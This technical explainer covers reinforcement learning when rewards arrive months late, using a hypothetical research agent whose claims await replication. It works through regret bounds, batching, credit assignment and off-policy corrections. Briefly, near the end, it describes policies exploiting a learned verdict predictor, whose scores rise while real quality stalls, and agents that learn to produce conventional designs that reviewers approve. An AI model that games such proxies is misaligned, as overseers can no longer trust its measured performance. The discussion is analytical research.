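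With the correction, the model found slower but better programs. In one comparison it reached a score of 0.67 using gradient boosting, compared with 0.62 without the correction. Across the tasks, the correction improved the best solutions by a modest 3.85% on average, while giving partial credit for unfinished programs improved results by 22%. Running times still fell during training with the correction, which Yang and colleagues attribute to good programs tending to be fast.

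The correction depends on how the system schedules its work. The formula assumes that each type of program gets a share of computing time equal to its probability. If a processor instead starts a new program whenever it finishes the last one, slow programs use more time, but in the long run fast and slow programs finish as often as the model chooses them. The bias then comes only from time limits and from the early period before the slow programs have finished.

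Replication is closer to this second arrangement, because the agent can submit new claims while old ones wait. Suppose it submits ten claims a day that take 30 days to check and ten that take 360. In the first year it receives 3,350 verdicts on the fast claims and only 50 on the slow ones. In the second year it receives 3,650 on each. Multiplying by the delay would then give each slow claim 12 times the weight of a fast one, even though there is no longer an imbalance to correct. Some correction would still make sense if slow replications used up scarce laboratory places.

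Developers of language models have found the same imbalance at the start of training. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that generates several batches of attempts before the first update, so that long attempts have time to finish. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes discarding some of the short attempts that finish early and limiting how many attempts from each dataset run at once.

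How long an attempt takes is often related to whether it succeeds. In *AsyncWebRL* (2026), which covers agents that carry out tasks on websites, failed attempts took an average of 12.5 steps at the start of training and successful ones took 5.1, mainly because failing agents kept going until they ran out of steps. A system that stops waiting for long attempts would therefore mostly discard failures. *DORA* (2026) warns that this distorts training methods that compare each attempt with its group's average. If three of eight attempts succeed quickly and five fail slowly, a system that stops after four have finished will calculate a success rate of 75% instead of 37.5%. Each success will then appear to be 25 points better than average instead of 62.5.

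For the agent with 30-day and 360-day claims, the safest approach is to group claims by submission date and train on a group only when all its verdicts have arrived. This removes the bias towards fast claims, but it delays every reward until the slowest verdict in its group arrives.

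## What changes when each claim comes from a long chain of decisions?

An agent can learn to carry out whole research projects instead of choosing from a fixed list of strategies. A 180-day wait then matters in two new ways. The agent has to learn about many decisions from a single verdict, and it has time for only about ten cycles in five years if the decisions in each cycle build on the verdicts from the last.

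Reinforcement learning treats each project as an episode. Suppose a project has four steps: the agent chooses a question, designs a test, analyses the data and reports a claim. The number of steps is the horizon, H, so here H = 4. The state is the situation in which the agent makes a decision. Before the analysis, for example, it might be "large sample, new data, one planned test". A policy specifies what the agent does in every state.

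If a project has four steps, with five possible states at each step and five options in each state, there are 20 states and 100 combinations of state and option. A policy without randomness picks one option for each of the 20 states, so there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, such policies. Testing each one separately is impossible. Reinforcement learning instead estimates how good each of the 100 combinations is, and every project provides evidence about four of them.

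This works only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the agent tries twenty analyses and reports the most striking one. If the state at the reporting step records only the chosen result, the project looks the same as one with a single planned analysis, although its claim is much less likely to replicate. In that case, the guarantees below no longer apply.

### When verdicts arrive thousands of projects late

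*Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* proves that delay adds to regret in this setting too, if the environment stays fixed. The extra regret depends on the average delay and doesn't grow with the number of episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, one version of the bound is

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + H × (number of combinations) × (average delay).

The learner in this model receives no information about an episode, not even the states it passed through, until the delay is over. A research agent knows immediately which data it collected and which analyses it ran, and waits only for the replication result. The paper predicts that the factor H disappears in that case, and proves that it does for one standard algorithm.

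For the invented agent, the smaller penalty is still 100 × 3,600 = 360,000, almost ten times the number of claims it makes in five years. The bound is so large because the learner, like UCB, may wait out the full delay separately for each combination. Later work removed most of the corresponding factor for bandits, so the factor of 100 may also be avoidable.

An agent also has to decide how often to revise its policy. It can update as soon as a verdict arrives, or wait until the number of results for some combination has grown by a set proportion, such as 100%. Waiting for the number to double at most doubles the ordinary part of the regret, up to constants. Updating after every 10% increase raises the ordinary part by only 10%, but makes the bound on the delay part about seven times as large as with doubling.

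In simulations, updating immediately worked best. The learner had to move along a chain of up to 30 positions, with a reward only at the far end, and feedback arrived 100 to 500 episodes late on average. Learners that waited for small increases did almost as well. The learner that waited for a doubling had higher regret, but the pattern of delays affected it least. A developer who finds it expensive to retrain a large model after every verdict can therefore collect verdicts into moderate batches with little loss in performance.

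### Adding a delay on purpose

If the value of each choice can change in any way from one project to the next, the delay costs more, as it does for bandits. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, studied this case with a learner that sees its own steps immediately and their losses late. This matches replication well, because a failed verdict can count as a loss at the final step. With S states in total, A options in each state and T projects, they proved that regret is at most of the order

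H^(5/2) × √(SAT) + H³ × √D + H⁴S²A,

ignoring logarithms, where D is the total delay. The first term is the cost of learning without delay, and the last doesn't grow with the number of projects. No method can have a delay term smaller than the order of H√D. In this model each step can lose up to 1, so a four-step project can lose up to 4. For the invented agent, H√D comes to about 31% of the largest possible loss, the same share as in the worst-case bandit bound.

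Kulkarni and colleagues' algorithm ignores the result of any project whose delay, counted in projects, exceeds √D / H. For the invented agent this limit is about 2,870 projects, and every verdict takes 3,600, so the algorithm would ignore all of them. With the same steady delay, the limit would reach 3,600 only in a plan for at least 57,600 projects, which would take almost eight years. The theorem describes what happens over very long periods and gives the agent no usable method for a five-year plan.

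More surprisingly, their method for the case without delay introduces one on purpose. To judge a policy fairly, the learner has to know how often that policy reaches each state. Earlier algorithms estimated this from old episodes, which came from different policies, or stopped updating the policy while they collected new episodes. Kulkarni and colleagues keep updating the policy and use later episodes to make the estimate for the old one. The learner accepts each later episode with a probability that depends on how likely the old policy was to make the same choices, so the accepted episodes are distributed as if the old policy had produced them.

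The learner has to wait for enough of these episodes before it can finish evaluating the old policy, so it deliberately delays its own feedback. The regret due to this delay is of the same order as the regret due to estimation error, apart from factors of H, so the delay doesn't change how fast regret grows with the number of states, options or projects. The method improved the best known bound from growing in proportion to S to growing with √S, which settled a question that had been open for six years.

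The method works only while the policy changes slowly. The old policy must be at most twice as likely as the new one to produce any given sequence of choices. In a four-step project, this holds if the probability of each choice falls by no more than about 16%. In a 200-step project, the limit is about 0.35% per choice.

With the published settings, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the invented agent's policy would stay close enough for about 240 projects, or 12 days. To keep it that close for the 180 days a verdict takes, the agent would have to make each update about 15 times smaller. A learner that chooses its own delay can end it before the policy has changed much, but it can't shorten a replication.

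### One verdict for many decisions

A failed replication doesn't show whether the question, the design, the analysis or the report was at fault. The agent can only find out by comparing many projects that differ in these respects. If it varies each step independently, it can use the same set of replication results for every comparison, such as large samples against small ones and cautious reports against bold ones.

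The effect of each step may be small and therefore hard to detect. An ordinary significance test needs just under 400 verdicts on each side to detect a difference of ten percentage points. If four steps contribute equally to that difference, each accounts for 2.5 points, and the test needs about 6,200 verdicts on each side. If 200 steps contribute equally, each accounts for 0.05 points, and the test needs nearly 16 million. The agent doesn't have to be certain about every step, because it loses only 0.05 points for a wrong choice at one of the 200. But if it gets half of them wrong, it loses five points.

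In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) showed that a learner given only one yes-or-no label per episode can shrink its average regret per episode towards zero with a manageable amount of computation. They assume that the labels follow a formula with a known form and unknown parameters. For replication, that formula would have to relate a project's whole history to its chance of success.

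### When checkpoints help

A designer could divide a project into segments and get independent feedback on each. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, worked out how much this helps. In their model, each step has a hidden reward, and the learner sees one result per segment. The result is either the sum of the segment's rewards, with noise added, or a yes-or-no outcome, where the probability of a yes depends on that sum.

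They found that extra segments barely help when the learner sees sums, because the learner can vary its choices between episodes and use regression to estimate what each choice contributes. A shopper could work out the price of each item in the same way, given enough receipts that show only totals.

With yes-or-no feedback, extra segments can help greatly. An S-shaped curve converts the sum of the rewards into the probability of a yes, so a total of 0 gives 50%, 0.4 gives 60% and 4.6 gives 99%. Near the ends of the curve, the answer is almost always the same and even a large improvement in the total hardly changes the probability, so the learner can't tell a good choice from a bad one. With m segments, each covers a smaller part of the total, which keeps the probabilities closer to 50%.

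Du and colleagues proved that regret contains a factor of about exp(H × r / 2m), where r is the largest possible reward for one step. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better. The table gives the value of this factor for different ranges of success rates.

| Range of success rates for whole projects | One verdict | Two segments | Four segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
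| 12% to 88% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1% to 99% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% to 99.9% | 32 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

The invented agent's success rates are between 50% and 60%, so this result gives it little reason to add checkpoints. Checkpoints would help more in a field where nearly all claims replicate or nearly all fail. Even there, the factor overstates the practical loss, because Du and colleagues measure regret in hidden rewards rather than successful replications. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% raises the hidden total by 2.3 but produces only nine more successes per thousand claims.

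The model also assumes that the checkpoints measure the same thing as the final verdict. But a reviewer may approve a design because it is conventional. An agent that learns from such approvals would produce conventional designs, whether or not their results replicate.

### Dividing a verdict among the steps

When checkpoints aren't available, the learner can try to divide the final reward among the steps. RUDDER, an influential early method of this kind from 2018, trains a neural network to predict the final reward from the steps so far. Each step's credit is the change in the prediction when that step is added to the input.

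Suppose the predicted chance of replication is 55% before a project starts. It falls to 50% after the agent chooses the question, rises to 62% after the design, drops to 40% after the analysis and stays there after the report. The claim then fails to replicate. The question gets −5 points, the design +12, the analysis −22 and the report 0. The remaining −40 points are the part of the failure that the network didn't predict. The total is −55, the difference between the outcome and the initial prediction. The method therefore moves the reward to earlier steps without changing its sum, so the best policy stays the same. The agent learns that the design was good even though the project failed.

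This division is only as accurate as the predictions, which the network has to learn from the same late verdicts. The network also learns which steps tend to precede failure, and those may not be the steps that cause it. If agents that choose small samples also tend to exaggerate in their reports, the prediction will fall as soon as the agent chooses a small sample, and the division will penalize the design for failures that the exaggeration caused. The agent can separate the two effects by sometimes writing a careful report on a small study.

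Later methods use other kinds of predictors. Du and colleagues mention one that was designed for segmented feedback and tested mostly by experiment. It is based on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Developers of language models also train separate models to score each step of a solution. These models need either human judgments of individual steps or many finished attempts from the same starting point, in which case the value of a step is the share of attempts that succeed after it.

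Checking many attempts from each step is easy for a mathematics problem with a known answer, because a computer can check thousands of them. In research, each attempt needs its own replication. With eight attempts from each of four steps, one project would use 32 replications, so the invented agent's 36,500 replications would cover only about 1,140 projects. These methods also require the agent to return to the same intermediate state. It can reload a dataset and analyse it again, but it can't always recruit the same patients for a second trial.

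### Ten cycles are enough to choose a strategy

After day 180, the invented agent receives verdicts and can revise its policy every day, but each verdict is on a claim it made 180 days earlier. If the agent uses that verdict to plan a new claim, it waits another 180 days to learn whether the new plan worked. It can therefore complete about ten cycles in five years, however often it updates, or only one if the lag equals the cancer biology project's average.

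Clinical trials have a similar structure, because doctors treat patients in groups and use the results from one group to plan the next. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, studied a learner that must divide T choices between two strategies into M batches and sees no results from a batch until it ends. They proved that, ignoring logarithms, the best possible worst-case regret is of the order of T raised to the power

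1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)).

| Batches (M) | Exponent | Order of worst-case regret for 36,500 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36,500 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 405 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 271 |
| 10 | 0.5005 | 192 |
| No limit | 1/2 | 191 |

The second batch removes most of the loss, and batches after the fourth remove little more. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to the single batch in the first row and to any number of strategies. With ten strategies, each figure for two or more batches is about three times as large. The paper also shows that choosing each batch's size based on earlier results is barely better than fixing the sizes in advance.

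The method is a form of successive elimination that compares the strategies only at the end of each batch. If no comparison has eliminated a strategy by the last batch, the learner uses the strategy with the higher average so far.

Each batch has to be larger than the last. With three batches and 36,500 claims, the first would contain about 400 claims, the second about 7,700 and the third the remaining 28,400. A large gap between strategies shows up after a few hundred claims, so the learner doesn't waste thousands on a very bad strategy. A small gap takes longer to detect, but using the worse strategy in the meantime does less harm per claim.

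Perchet and colleagues simulated strategies with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, the same as the invented agent's. With normally distributed rewards and between 10,000 and 40,000 choices, their method used five batches of increasing size and did better than UCB2, a version of the upper confidence bound method that used roughly 50 batches. They also considered a medical study in which each batch takes six months to produce results. Their method would finish the study in a year and a half, whereas UCB2 could need 56 batches, which would take 28 years.

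An agent that submits 20 claims every day has equal batches rather than growing ones, with 3,600 claims in each 180-day period. For equal batches, Perchet and colleagues' bound adds T × Δ / M to the usual regret, where Δ is the gap between the two strategies. With ten batches, the added term is 365 successful replications for a gap of 0.10 and 1,825 for a gap of 0.50.

The agent could create growing batches by pausing until each batch's verdicts arrive. At 20 claims a day, the three-batch plan would then take six years instead of five, because the agent would be idle for 360 days. Regret covers only the claims the agent makes, so it excludes the 7,200 claims the agent could have made in that time. If time is the limit, the agent should keep working. If the limit is a budget for a fixed number of replications, pausing loses no claims and avoids spending money on a poor strategy.

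These figures assume the worst possible gap. When the gap is fixed, the number of batches matters more. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) describes an elimination method whose regret is about T^(1/M) times the usual amount. For 36,500 claims, this factor is 33 with three batches and 2.9 with ten. With about ln T batches, or 10.5 here, the factor stays constant as T grows. A 180-day lag therefore leaves just about enough cycles to choose among strategies, but a two-year lag would not.

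### When later steps depend on earlier ones

Learning a policy for a long chain of decisions can take many more cycles. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* how many times a learner must deploy a new policy before it finds a nearly optimal one. The learner can run many episodes with each policy, but it sees the results only when it prepares the next one. They assumed that d known features describe each combination of state and option, and that rewards and the chances of reaching each next state depend linearly on those features.

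If the learner can deploy only deterministic policies, it can need a number of deployments proportional to d × H. Randomised policies let it explore many directions at once, but it can still need about H deployments, up to a logarithmic factor. A learner that hasn't found out what works at one step can't reliably reach later steps, so each deployment extends its knowledge by only a few steps. Huang and colleagues give the example of a treatment with several stages. If the first stage doesn't help, patients leave, and the doctors learn little about the later stages.

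Their lower bound for randomised policies is of the order of H divided by the base-d logarithm of N × H, with the logarithm rounded up, where N is the number of episodes per deployment. With ten features and 3,600 projects per deployment, the bound is less than one for a four-step project, so the horizon is no obstacle. For a 200-step project it is about 33 deployments, which would take about 16 years at 180 days each.

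But a research agent needs verdicts only to learn which finished projects are good. It can learn which states it can reach without them, because it sees immediately whether a design produced usable data or a program ran. It can therefore change its policy every day while it learns how to complete projects. With 20 projects per deployment, the lower bound for 200 steps is about 50 deployments, or only 50 days at one deployment a day.

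Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, analysed a learner that separates these two tasks. It first explores without seeing any rewards, using H deployments, one for each step. It can then find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function it is given. A research agent could follow a similar plan and estimate the reward function from the verdicts on its exploratory projects, but this estimate would contain errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

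The plan would require few cycles but many projects. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Qiao and Wang's algorithm needs d²H⁵/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy. For ten features, four steps and an error of a tenth of the largest possible reward, this is 640,000 projects, or 88 years' work for the invented agent. The known lower bound is 10,000 projects. The true requirement could lie anywhere between these figures, so five years might or might not be enough.

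The agent would also perform badly while it explored. Qiao and Wang state that no learner with optimal regret can be efficient in this sense, because the definition requires every deployment to be the same size. An agent with ten equal deployments makes a tenth of its claims before it has learned anything.

Some problems, such as running a research programme indefinitely, have no natural last step. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) studies such problems, with later rewards counting for less. It proves that even a learner that can examine any state and get exact answers can need at least on the order of ln ln d batches to solve the problem with a reasonable number of questions, where d is the number of features. This number grows extremely slowly, and is only 2.6 for a million features. The result therefore doesn't rule out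 success within ten cycles, but it doesn't guarantee it either. In the same model, the learner can solve problems with a fixed last step in a single batch, because it can start from any state without having to reach it first.

### When each project needs the previous verdict

A 180-day lag thus leaves enough cycles to choose among strategies, and possibly enough to train a policy for whole projects if verdicts are plentiful. But when each project builds on the verdict from the one before, the invented agent can complete at most ten in a row, one per cycle, however fast it works.

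The agent can avoid some of the waiting by building on claims that nobody has replicated yet. Suppose a result takes five projects, each relying on the one before, and each claim has a 60% chance of being sound if the previous claim is. If the agent completes all five without waiting, the chance that every claim is sound is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. To have about a 95% chance of at least one sound chain, it would need 37 separate attempts, or 185 claims. At 20 claims a day, this is about nine days' work, and the verdicts all arrive 180 days later.

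An agent that waits for replication results before starting the next stage needs far fewer claims. At each stage it can submit five different claims that build on the last success, with a 99% chance that at least one replicates. Over five stages it submits 25 claims and again has about a 95% chance of completing the chain, but this takes 900 days. At the average price of the cancer biology replications, the faster plan would cost about $9.7 million and the slower one about $1.3 million.

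## What can a reward teach after the policy that earned it has been replaced?

A verdict that arrives after 180 days still holds for the claim it tested, but it may no longer measure how well the agent works. This was not a problem in the stochastic bandit model, because strategy A's claims replicated 60% of the time no matter who chose it or when. But training changes the agent's policy, so by July the agent may pick different projects than it did in January and carry them out differently. The verdicts on its January claims are then stale rewards.

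If the invented agent updates its policy once a day, every verdict has a version lag of 180 updates. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, distinguish this lag from drift, which is how far the current policy's probabilities have moved from those of the policy that acted. Drift is what makes old verdicts harder to learn from. A policy may barely change over 180 tiny updates, whereas a new base model (the pretrained model that further training starts from) can change it substantially in one step.

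### Using an old reward as if it were new

Policy-gradient methods make rewarded actions more likely. Suppose a policy chooses strategy A with probability p and strategy B otherwise. A single adjustable number θ determines p, and raising θ raises p. After each success, REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, raises θ by a small step size times 1 − p if the claim used A, or lowers θ by the step size times p if it used B. A failure earns a reward of 0 and leaves θ unchanged.

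The old policy chose A for 20% of its claims, and the current one chooses it for 80%. As before, A's claims replicate 60% of the time and B's 50%. From 100 fresh claims, the agent can expect 48 successes with A and 10 with B, for a total push of 48 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.8 = +1.6, towards the better strategy. From 100 old claims, it can expect 12 successes with A and 40 with B. If it treats these claims as fresh, the total push is 12 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.8 = −29.6, towards the worse strategy. This happens even though all the verdicts are correct, because B has more successes only as a result of the old policy using it more.

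If the agent kept training on those 100 claims, it would end up choosing A 23% of the time, which is A's share of the old successes. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, when no reward is negative, this kind of training pulls the policy towards a copy of the old one, with each action weighted by the reward it earned.

Subtracting a baseline, such as the old claims' average reward of 0.52, corrects the direction in this example, but it can fail with three actions. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the actions earn 0, 0.8 and 1, and the old policy chose them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.58. The best action beats this average by 0.42 and the second-best by 0.22, but the second-best appears six times as often. Its total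 push is therefore about three times as large, and the policy converges to the second-best action.

Penalties can do more harm. If a failure counts as −1, training on old failures keeps pushing down the probability of actions the agent has already abandoned. Le Roux and colleagues point out that this push has no lower limit and can eventually wreck the model. Fresh data avoids the problem because abandoned actions no longer appear in it.

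### Correcting with importance weights

The agent can correct for this by multiplying each old reward by an importance weight, which is the current policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. A claim from A gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and a claim from B gets 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The 12 old successes with A then count as 48 and the 40 with B count as 10. These are the totals the agent would expect from 100 fresh claims, and the push is again +1.6.

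This works in general. Write μ(a) for the old policy's probability of action a, π(a) for the current policy's, and r(a) for the action's average reward. The average of the weighted rewards under the old policy is

Σ μ(a) × [π(a) / μ(a)] × r(a) = Σ π(a) × r(a),

which is the current policy's average reward. The old probabilities cancel, and they cancel in the same way when the agent calculates its update. The correction is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, however old the data are. It does assume that r(a) hasn't changed in the meantime and that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the current one takes.

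The price is noise. Of five old claims, one from A and four from B, the single claim from A carries 80% of the total weight. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Five claims count as five only when their weights are equal. With weights of 4, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, the sum is 5 and the sum of squares is 16.25, so they count as 5² / 16.25, or about 1.5. At the same ratio, 3,600 old verdicts would count as about 1,100.

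Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stable Asynchrony* that an update has roughly the same variance as one computed from a number of fresh samples equal to the effective sample size. They therefore multiply the learning rate they would use on fresh data by the square root of the effective share of the sample. If 31% of the sample is effective, the learning rate falls to about 55% of its fresh-data value. In their training runs, the effective sample size also fell before performance collapsed.

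### Why long projects are harder to reweight

An agent built on a language model makes many choices per claim. It writes its plans, code and report as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token is a choice with its own probability. The weight for the whole project is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the current policy is 1% more likely than the old one to write each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and if it is 1% less likely, the weight is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

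In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel. Suppose each token's ratio is equally likely to be 1.01 or 0.99, independently of the rest. The effective share is then 90% after 1,000 tokens and 37% after 10,000. A research project could easily run to 100,000 tokens, where the share falls to about one in 22,000. The agent would then learn about as much from all 3,600 pending verdicts as from one fresh verdict.

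This is the exponential growth in variance that *VESPO* (2026) describes. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of drift between the two policies. A sample's effective contribution shrinks exponentially with their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The weights can even become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. According to *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training framework verl limits the logarithm of the weight to 20, which still allows a weight of nearly 500 million.

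Many systems avoid the product by weighting each token separately. Hu and colleagues explain that a token's weight adjusts for how likely the current policy is to make that choice in that situation, but not for how likely it is to reach the situation. If the old policy collected small samples and the current one collects large ones, token weights can correct for changes in how the agent would analyse a small sample, but not for how rarely it now has one.

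Their bound on the resulting error is 2 × A × (total drift)², where A is the most that one choice can change the expected reward, and total drift is the sum of the largest shifts in the policy's probabilities at each step. If A = 1 and the largest shift at each of a project's 200 decisions is 0.1 percentage points, the total drift is 0.2 and the error is at most eight points, which is nearly as large as the gap between the invented agent's strategies. If each shift is half a point, the bound exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing.

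### Capping the weights

A learner can also limit the weights directly, which makes its estimates less noisy but biased. The table shows the effect on the 100 old claims. Each estimate is the weighted sum of successes divided by the sum of the weights. The current policy's true success rate is 58%.

| Largest weight allowed | Weights for A and B | Estimated success rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
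| No limit | 4 and 0.25 | 58% | 31 |
| 2 | 2 and 0.25 | 57% | 42 |
| 1 | 1 and 0.25 | 55% | 64 |
| No weighting | 1 and 1 | 52% | 100 |

The 55% in the third row is the success rate of a policy that chooses A and B equally often. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) proved in *IMPALA* that, in general, truncating the weights makes the learner evaluate a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one. They truncated the weights in V-trace, their correction for experience gathered by many machines whose policies were several updates behind the central learner's. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (2019) adds that, for any fixed limit on the weights, the bias increases as the old and current policies move apart.

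A smoother option is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a power of 0 makes them all equal. In the example, a power of one half gives weights of 2 and 0.5, which produce the same estimate and effective sample size as a limit of 1. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) adapts the power to how unequal the weights are.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method from 2017, clips the objective instead. With the usual range of 20%, an above-average result stops affecting the update once the current policy is over 20% more likely than the old one to take the action that produced it, and a below-average result does so once the action is over 20% less likely. This limits how far the policy moves, and it works well when the data are a few updates old.

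On very stale data, PPO's clipping makes updates pull the policy back towards the old one. In the two-strategy example, PPO would ignore A's successes and B's failures, which favour A, but still learn from A's failures and B's successes. With the old average as the baseline, the total push is about −7, back towards the old policy. An agent that compared itself in this way with its policy of 180 days ago could never move far from that policy.

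Le Roux and colleagues give old successes full weight but reduce the weight of old failures as the policy becomes less likely to repeat them. This works well for mathematics problems, where any correct solution is worth imitating, but less well for research strategies, because a poor strategy used often will also have many successes. Without a baseline, their rule would push the agent in the example towards B.

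Some evidence also suggests that exact weighting isn't always worthwhile. Yao and colleagues tested GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several attempts at the same task, and found that removing the weights made almost no difference as long as they kept clipping. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that unclipped weights did worse than no correction in one of two runs. In the setting that *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) analyses, leaving the weights out gives the best convergence rate. These results come from tasks that a computer can check in seconds, with policies that had usually drifted far less than a research agent's might in half a year.

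### Where delay enters the convergence bound

*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how delay slows this kind of training. It analyses learners that weight whole attempts and compare several attempts at each task. Raw weights stay unbiased at any delay, but delay spreads them out, so the learner has to limit them to control the noise, and the limit causes bias. Once the noise is controlled, delay affects the paper's bound only through that bias.

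Group-mass capping is designed to remove as little weight as possible. It scales down the weights of a group of attempts only if their average exceeds a limit. Suppose four attempts have weights of 4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and the limit is 1.28, as in the paper's experiments. The average is 1.5, so the method multiplies all four weights by about 0.85, which lowers the average by 0.22. An earlier method, TIC-GRPO, applies the limit to each attempt and would discard the one with a weight of 4, which lowers the average by 1.0.

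For a step size η, N updates, a limit of 1 + ε and a version lag of τ updates, they bound the average squared gradient by the order of

1 / (ηN) + (1 + ε)η + [(1 + ε)³ / ln²(1 + 2ε)] × η⁴ × (the average of τ⁴).

A gradient of zero means that no small change to the policy would improve it. The policy's parameters can move a distance of order ητ (the step size times the lag) before a reward arrives, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that distance. The bias is at most proportional to the divergence, and the bound contains the square of the bias, which gives the fourth power. Doubling the lag therefore multiplies the last term by 16, unless the learner also halves its step size.

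With TIC-GRPO, the last term grows as 1/ε⁴ when the limit is tight, and with group-mass capping it grows as 1/ε². At ε = 0.28, group-mass capping makes the coefficient about 250 times smaller. The practical gain is more modest because the step size can be tuned for each method, and the delay term is then about a third as large as with TIC-GRPO. In a test with attempts 128 updates old, group-mass capping solved 59% of problems, compared with 55% for TIC-GRPO and 35% for ordinary GRPO.

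Larger groups also help, because the average weight stays closer to 1 and the method has to intervene less often. If the two policies are similar enough to keep every weight within a fixed range, raising the group size from 8 to 32 cuts the delay term by over 40%. For a research agent, though, that would take four times as many replications.

For a steady lag and the best step size, the delay term is on the order of (τ / N)^(4/5). The hypothetical agent's lag is about a tenth of its five-year project, so the term is roughly 0.16, ignoring constants. Updating ten times a day instead of once would not change the term, because both τ and N would grow tenfold. Only a shorter wait or a longer project reduces it, as in the worst-case bandit bound.

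The theorem assumes that every attempt eventually gets its reward and that the delay is unrelated to the result, but both assumptions may fail for replication. The theorem also measures only how close the policy comes to a point where small changes stop helping, and a policy at such a point can still be poor.

### Four uses for an old verdict

An agent can use a stale reward in different ways, and each requires different records.

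| Use | What to store with the verdict | After a change of base model |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight it | Every action, its context and its probability at the time | Rarely works |
| Train a model to predict verdicts | The full claim, with its data and code | Works if new claims resemble old ones |
| Update a strategy's success rate | The strategy and the model version | Works if the new model uses the strategy equally well |
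| Discard it | The model version and the probabilities, to measure drift | Always possible |

Reweighting needs the probabilities that the agent used when it acted. Recalculating them later may give different numbers. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that text-generation software and training software assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. Storing the original probabilities for all 36,500 claims would take only about 29 gigabytes, at 100,000 tokens per claim and eight bytes per token.

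The old policy's records can't show how well an action works if that policy never tried it. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that weighting the records then gives a biased estimate, which neither clipping nor more data will correct. Weighting in effect gives every untried action a reward of zero. If the current policy uses an untried strategy for 30% of its claims and 60% of those replicate, the estimate of the policy's success rate will be 18 points too low. If the designer scores successes as 0 and failures as −1, the estimate will be too high instead, because a reward of zero now counts as a success.

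If the old policy had a one-in-a-million chance of taking some approach, that approach almost certainly doesn't appear among 3,600 claims, even though language models give every token some probability and so could in principle have tried it. A change of base model creates the same problem for nearly every claim, because the new model would hardly ever write the old one's exact text.

Weighting by strategy instead of by token avoids much of this. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) calculates the weights from a summary of each action, which lowers the variance. The two-strategy example does the same by giving every claim from A a weight of 4, whatever its wording. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023) note in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* that the estimate is unbiased only if the summary captures everything about the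 action that affects the reward. The label "looks for anomalies in existing data" may not meet this condition, because it doesn't capture how carefully the agent looked.

**Predicting verdicts** works without the old probabilities. The agent's developers train a second model on old claims and their verdicts, and it can then score a new claim immediately, whichever model wrote it. This was hard in a public contest. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, ten teams scored 132 social-behavioural claims in the first round, and none had a Brier score (the mean squared error of a probability forecast) better than 0.25, which is the score for always answering 50%.

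In the second round, the best model from each of the 15 teams beat that score. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median chance of ranking a successful claim above a failed one rose from 53% to 66%. But the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* shows that the models still scored failed claims too high. Earlier, the three AI systems described in *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* could not tell replicable claims from the rest. An agent's own predictor would have more to learn from, since 20 new verdicts arrive every day.

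The predictor also becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied models that learn human preferences from an early policy's outputs. During training, the policy's outputs become less like the ones people judged, and the predicted score keeps rising while the real quality stagnates or falls. Even unlimited old data may not prevent this, because the model that best fits the old outputs may fit the new ones badly.

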